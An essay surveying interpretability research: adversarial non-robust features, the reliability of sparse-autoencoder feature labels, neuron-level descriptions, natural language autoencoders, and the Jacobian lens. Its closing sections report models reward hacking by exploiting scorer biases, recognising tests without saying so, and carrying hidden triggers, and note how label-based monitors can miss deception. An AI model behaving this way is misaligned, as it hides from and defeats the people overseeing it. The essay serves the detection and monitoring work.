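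If superposition is the main cause, the change that makes a network classify a cat as a deer could be a mixture of many weak features, each of which might make sense to a person, rather than a single hidden property of deer. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, similarly suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

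The superposition explanation still requires predictive patterns. A network that learns only from cats labelled "deer" can't recognise ordinary deer unless the mixture, or part of it, also occurs in pictures of deer. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks combine features that are individually useful, which would explain the result, but they did not test this.

### Artefacts

In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner objected that both sides of the debate had overlooked a possibility. Critics treated non-robust features as noise and defenders treated them as properties of the data, but some may be artefacts, which are reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument or method interacts with the world. Buckner's examples show that an artefact can mislead people until they know its cause:

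- **The Doppler effect.** The horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch, although the horn itself doesn't change. Weather forecasters use the same effect to measure how fast storms are moving.
- **The Gibbs phenomenon.** If one approximates a signal that jumps from 0 to 1 by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots to about 1.09 next to the jump, however many waves one adds. The overshoot shows correctly where the jump is but gives the wrong height. It might help someone timing heartbeats and endanger a patient if someone used it to set a pacemaker's voltage.
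- **Checkerboard patterns.** Early image generators left faint grids in their pictures. Researchers traced the grids to a step in the networks' design and learned to reduce them.

Buckner also gives an example of a real pattern that people can't see. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to us may look strikingly patterned to another bird.

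Buckner connects the debate with Goodman's puzzle about green and grue. Quine thought that evolution had given people a sense of similarity that favours properties like green. Non-robust features are outside this sense, but Quine also expected sciences to rely on it less as they matured. A science could therefore use features that people can't perceive if they improved its predictions, though explanations based on them might never feel satisfying. Buckner recommends classifying non-robust features, finding out which architectures and settings produce them, and checking whether different methods find the same ones.

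### Three tests of validity

An image feature that people cannot see can be valid even if nobody understands it yet. To count as valid, it should pass three tests that each rule out a different kind of mistake. It should be predictive on new data, stable across training methods, and causally used by the network.

Requiring a pattern to predict labels on new data rules out noise and bugs. The patterns in standard adversarial examples meet this requirement. A model trained on them with labels assigned by the fixed rule reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary test images, even though the visible content of its training images would have taught it the wrong labels. The adversarial examples that Nakkiran built not to transfer between models do not meet the requirement.

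A feature that stays useful across different methods is more likely to be a property of the images than an artefact of one method. The evidence for non-robust features is mixed. They carry over between networks with different random starting weights and between many architectures. They also survive small changes to the image. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured standard adversarial examples, 95.1% kept the wrong label, compared with 3.9% of those built not to transfer. But in Li and colleagues' results, non-robust features lost most of their usefulness under other kinds of training. A person who studied them might therefore learn as much about the effects of training on labels as about the objects in the images.

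A feature can fail this test without being an artefact. Plumage markings that are invisible to people would fail if the only other observers were people, and infrared signs of ripeness would fail if the other networks used ordinary cameras. The comparison is fair only if the other methods could detect the pattern and it would help with their tasks.

A network causally uses a pattern only if it relies on the pattern when it classifies ordinary images. A successful attack doesn't establish this, because it shows only that changing the pattern changes the answer, which could also be due to a bug. The networks in the relabelling experiment evidently did rely on such patterns, but the visible content of their training images was misleading, so their training favoured the patterns more than ordinary training would. The evidence for ordinary networks is indirect. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments,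 training a network to resist attacks lowered its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 94.1% to 87.8%. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from non-robust features, but this kind of training also changes much else. A better test would erase the patterns from ordinary images, leave the visible content unchanged, and compare the loss of accuracy with the effect of random changes of the same size.

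## What a human label for a feature does and does not show

Most of the faint patterns that fool image classifiers have no names, but researchers have published English labels for the features of many sparse autoencoders trained on language models. Anyone can search the website Neuronpedia for "coffee" and find features with that word in their labels. Whether such a label helps someone understand the model depends on where it came from and how well it performs in tests.

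### Examples leave the concept open

Most labels are guesses about what a feature's most strongly activating inputs have in common. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that such labels are unreliable because several concepts can fit the same examples. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the set of things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes its links to other concepts. For example, someone who knows the meaning of "cat" knows that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A list of activating inputs covers only part of a concept's extension.

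One of Räz's cases comes from Network Dissection, which found an aeroplane detector in a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. But the part of a photograph that shows an aeroplane also shows a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the network may be detecting the tube. Quine described the same problem for language. Someone who hears a foreign word whenever a rabbit runs past can't tell from these occasions alone whether the word means a rabbit or a part of one.

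A further difficulty is that Network Dissection chooses from a fixed list of labels, and the best label on the list may still be wrong if the right one isn't there. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the same point about explanations in his "bad lot" argument. Researchers can avoid the list by training a probe on their own examples of a concept, but these examples may also fit several concepts.

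Take a feature that is active on the phrase "a cup of coffee". At least three labels fit, and only other phrases can separate them:

| Phrase | "Coffee" | "The letters *coff*" | "Whatever follows *cup of*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cup of coffee | active | active | active |
| an espresso machine | active | inactive | inactive |
| a wooden coffin | inactive | active | inactive |
| a cup of poison | inactive | inactive | active |

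Räz recommends combining several methods and using synthetic data, which lets researchers control what varies. For example, they could generate aeroplanes that don't look like tubes, and tubes that aren't aeroplanes. No set of tests excludes every rival label, but a rival that survives many varied tests will predict almost the same activations as the favoured one. The remaining doubt matters little to someone who only wants to predict the feature on similar inputs, but it matters more on unusual inputs, where the two labels may predict different activations. The network's "animal" dimension passed several checks before a comparison with people showed that it also covers cages.

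### A feature for coffee that responds to coffins

Freiesleben (2026) requires more than a match with examples. On this account, a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

- It becomes active when the input contains instances of the concept.
- Changing it changes the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions.

For example, a unit represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve sums it could solve before. A unit that was active on every input would meet the first condition for every concept, so a proper test also needs inputs where the concept is absent.

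Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used Freiesleben's conditions to check published labels. They studied Llama 3.1 8B with 32 sparse autoencoders, one per layer, each with about 32,000 features. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the labels after reading texts that activated each feature. Ronge and colleagues recorded when a feature was active on short texts, then steered the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of the feature's contribution.

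Some labels matched their features' behavior well. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

A feature in layer 29 had a similar label, "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". The researchers suppressed it and had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model stopped writing "coffin" but used words such as "casket" instead. The idea of a coffin remained, so by Freiesleben's second condition the feature doesn't represent coffins. It seems to concern spelling, which would make sense three layers from the end of the model, just before the model produces its next piece of text.

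Other labels failed in different ways:

| Label | Where the feature was active |
|---|---|
| "the word 'Morocco'" and related concepts | words such as "morsel" and "morals" |
| "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | "exposure" in any context, including photography |
| "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | phrases such as "cup of poison", but not "coffee" on its own |
| "climate change and its impacts" | about 97% of all tokens |

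Similar features were also hard to tell apart by their labels. Layer 18 had five features with "coffee" in their labels. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted its label closely, such as "WiFi" for the feature about café culture. The intended feature was the most active of the five for only two of the five lists, compared with an average of one by chance. Across all layers, they found more than 150 features with "coffee" in the label. Three of these had identical labels but were active on different parts of the same text and had different effects when used for steering.

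A label that fits a feature's activity may still not predict how steering the feature will change the model's output. Ronge and colleagues strengthened a tennis feature while the model completed "My favorite sport is". At a low setting, the answer changed from baseball to soccer, with no mention of tennis. At twice that setting, the model wrote about tennis before moving on to other sports.

These are selected examples from one fairly small model, and Ronge and colleagues did not measure how often labels fail. They argue that a few easily found failures are reason enough for caution in safety-critical uses. The failures may also come from the program that wrote the label rather than from the feature. "The letters *coff*" is a good description, and someone who uses it can predict the feature better than someone who relies on the published label.

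### Different dictionaries from the same data

The features themselves may also depend on chance, which better labels would not fix. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in several layers of three language models. Autoencoders that penalise the total size of the active entries were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of entries active. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

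Two dictionaries can break the same activations into different features and both be accurate. For example, a model might represent red apples, green apples, red cars and green cars, with each activation the sum of a colour direction and an object direction. One dictionary has entries for red, green, apple and car, and uses two of them for each activation. Another has an entry for each combination, such as "red apple", and uses one at a time. Both rebuild every activation exactly, and a person could label all eight entries correctly.

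The difference matters for the domain requirement, because only the dictionary with separate entries for colours and objects divides the representation into human domains. A researcher who saw only the other dictionary might conclude that the model has no separate representation of colour. To choose between the dictionaries, the researcher would have to intervene on the model, for instance by changing only the colour direction and checking whether the model then treats red apples and red cars as green.

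The size of the dictionary also affects which features researchers find. Ronge and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which a single San Francisco feature in a dictionary of one million entries became two features in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million.

Labeling the network's own neurons, which don't change when someone trains another autoencoder, avoids these choices. Researchers had mostly given up on this because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they gave up too soon. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project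 Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in another language model.

Part of the change comes from better tools. One neuron responded to the Titanic and seemed to have several other, unrelated functions, but in many of the seemingly unrelated cases the next word was "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it used only earlier words. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single function.

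The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions of neurons by using them rather than by judging how plausible they sound. Its tests include detecting which texts activate a neuron, simulating its activations and composing new inputs for it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. A label can therefore be good enough to find a useful component even if it doesn't capture everything the component does.

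### Understanding without a name

Researchers can also study a feature that has no label. They can locate it, predict when it will be active, and change it to measure the effect.

The layer-29 coffee feature shows that naming a feature, predicting its activity and explaining how the network computes it are separate abilities. Someone who has only the published label can name the feature but will make wrong predictions about "espresso" and "coffin". Recording the feature's activity on a few thousand words would probably let another person predict it well without ever seeing the label. Neither person can yet explain how the network computes it.

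Some of the dispute over human concepts comes from people using "interpretable" to refer to different abilities. If it means that a person can name a feature with an existing word, the requirement that concepts match human quality dimensions is nearly true by definition, since an existing word fits only a feature that matches an existing concept. People who think regular geometry is enough can accept this, because they are mostly interested in prediction, control and explanation. The circle of weekdays has a familiar name, but they value it because someone who knows its shape can move an activation from Monday to Tuesday.

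The arguments for convexity suggest that people can learn a convex concept from fewer examples. This is relevant to how quickly someone learns to predict a feature, but not directly to whether they can control it or explain the computation behind it.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim disagree with what the domain requirement implies about names, since they want new words for concepts that existing words fit badly. Pierucci and colleagues go further and allow that researchers might predict and control a feature that no word could adequately name. An opponent could show them wrong about a particular feature by describing it well enough for others to predict it.

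The deepest disagreement is about what counts as explaining a feature. Suppose researchers can state exactly how a network computes a feature from earlier ones and how later layers use it, but don't know what it represents. A supporter of regular geometry could say that they understand the feature, while a supporter of the domain requirement could reply that they have only restated the arithmetic. The line-break study partly supports the second view, because its researchers made little progress until they had a good description of the quantities the model represented. But people may not need that description once they have found the explanation.

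### Natural language autoencoders

Newer tools produce a description of a whole activation vector, so that nobody has to label its features one by one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models for this. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. If its attempt is ĥ and the average activation is h̄, the share of the variation that the text recovers is

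1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²).

A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Both models begin as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer in question. Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and writes summaries of what a language model might be processing at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. The text then recovers 30–40% of the variation.
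2. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, while the reconstructor keeps improving. This raises the share to 60–80%.

At 70%, the typical error is still √0.3 ≈ 0.55 times as large as it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average.

The two models could do this with a private code that only looks like English. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the text, shuffled its points and translated it into French. The share fell only slightly each time, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the recovered information.

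The descriptions also contain many false statements about the input, and further training didn't make these rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

Editing a description of a model's activation can change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, changed related words to match, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even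 numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and random changes had less effect. The descriptions therefore capture, if imperfectly, something the model uses.

The remaining 20–40% of the variation does not measure how many alien features a model has. Some of it may be detail that doesn't fit in a description, which has at most about 500 tokens, and some may be the reconstructor's error. But some could be information that the model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that it might be unable to describe, even if other methods can detect it. The method may also favour familiar concepts, as other searches do, because training starts from summaries in ordinary English. And a description doesn't explain the computation, because it gives no information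 about the geometry of a representation or the algorithm that uses it.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a list of single words. It is based on how the activation affects what the model might write, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains:

1. Take the activation at one layer and position in a text, and calculate how a tiny change to it would change the model's final layer, at that position and all later ones.
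2. Average the results over many positions in a thousand texts. This gives one matrix J for each layer.
3. Multiply a new activation h by J, and convert the result into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, as the model itself does with its final layer.

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging matters because an activation might promote a word in one context for reasons that have little to do with its usual role. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens gave "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote only the sentence.

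Each token has its own direction in the latent space. The J-space consists of the points reached by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer. The researchers also computed vectors for concepts from prompts such as "Tell me about [concept]". Typically, only 6–7% of such a vector's variation lay in the J-space.

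That small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then tried to change the item, for example from soccer to rugby, and counted a success when the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. Swapping the J-space parts of the two concept vectors succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size. When the researchers also prevented the new concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, swapping the remainders had no effect.

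The share of an activation's variation that a method recovers is therefore a poor guide to how much it recovers of what matters. The two methods' figures also aren't comparable, because a reconstructor can infer a lot from 500 tokens of prose that a sum of 25 fixed directions can't express. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model writes.

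A feature that lies outside the J-space, and so is missing from the lens's results, can still be useful to the model and familiar to people. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to predict the next word of a story set in the past, it used the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared among the lens's top results. The word did appear when they asked the model for the time of the events, although the model had used the tense in both cases.

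The lens is also limited for concepts that people lack, because it outputs single tokens. If a concept has no word, the lens can give only related words, and a reader would face Räz's problem of deciding what they have in common. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but it also produces tokens from the existing vocabulary.

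### What monitors can look for

Mistaken and missing labels matter most for oversight. Developers usually build a monitor to detect a category they have specified in advance, such as deception. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for example, describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. If a monitor relied on a feature labelled "deception" that was actually active on words like "lie" and "trick", it would flag crime novels and miss a deceptive answer that avoided those words. And if a model's harmful behaviour depended on a distinction nobody had thought of, developers would have no reason to build a monitor for that distinction.

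Natural language autoencoders reduce this problem because nobody has to choose a category first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit 47 supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. AI agents had to find out what linked the model's odd habits. Sparse autoencoders gave them features for individual habits, but not the idea of exploiting a biased scorer. The natural language autoencoder's text included this idea, and agents with access to that text could identify the cause without seeing the model's training data.

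The same method can detect signs that a model recognises a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated such recognition in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in its answers. But on an evaluation that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions revealed less than the model's written responses did, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Describing every token would take a lot of compute, since each description is about 500 tokens long. When the descriptions show no sign of recognition, the signs may therefore be in tokens that the researchers did not sample.

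Anthropic now treats such tools as a practical priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks to focus on work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people have less to read. Another is that developers increasingly need to investigate why models misbehave. Lindsey also writes that complete mechanistic accounts have been difficult to produce, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious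 reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.
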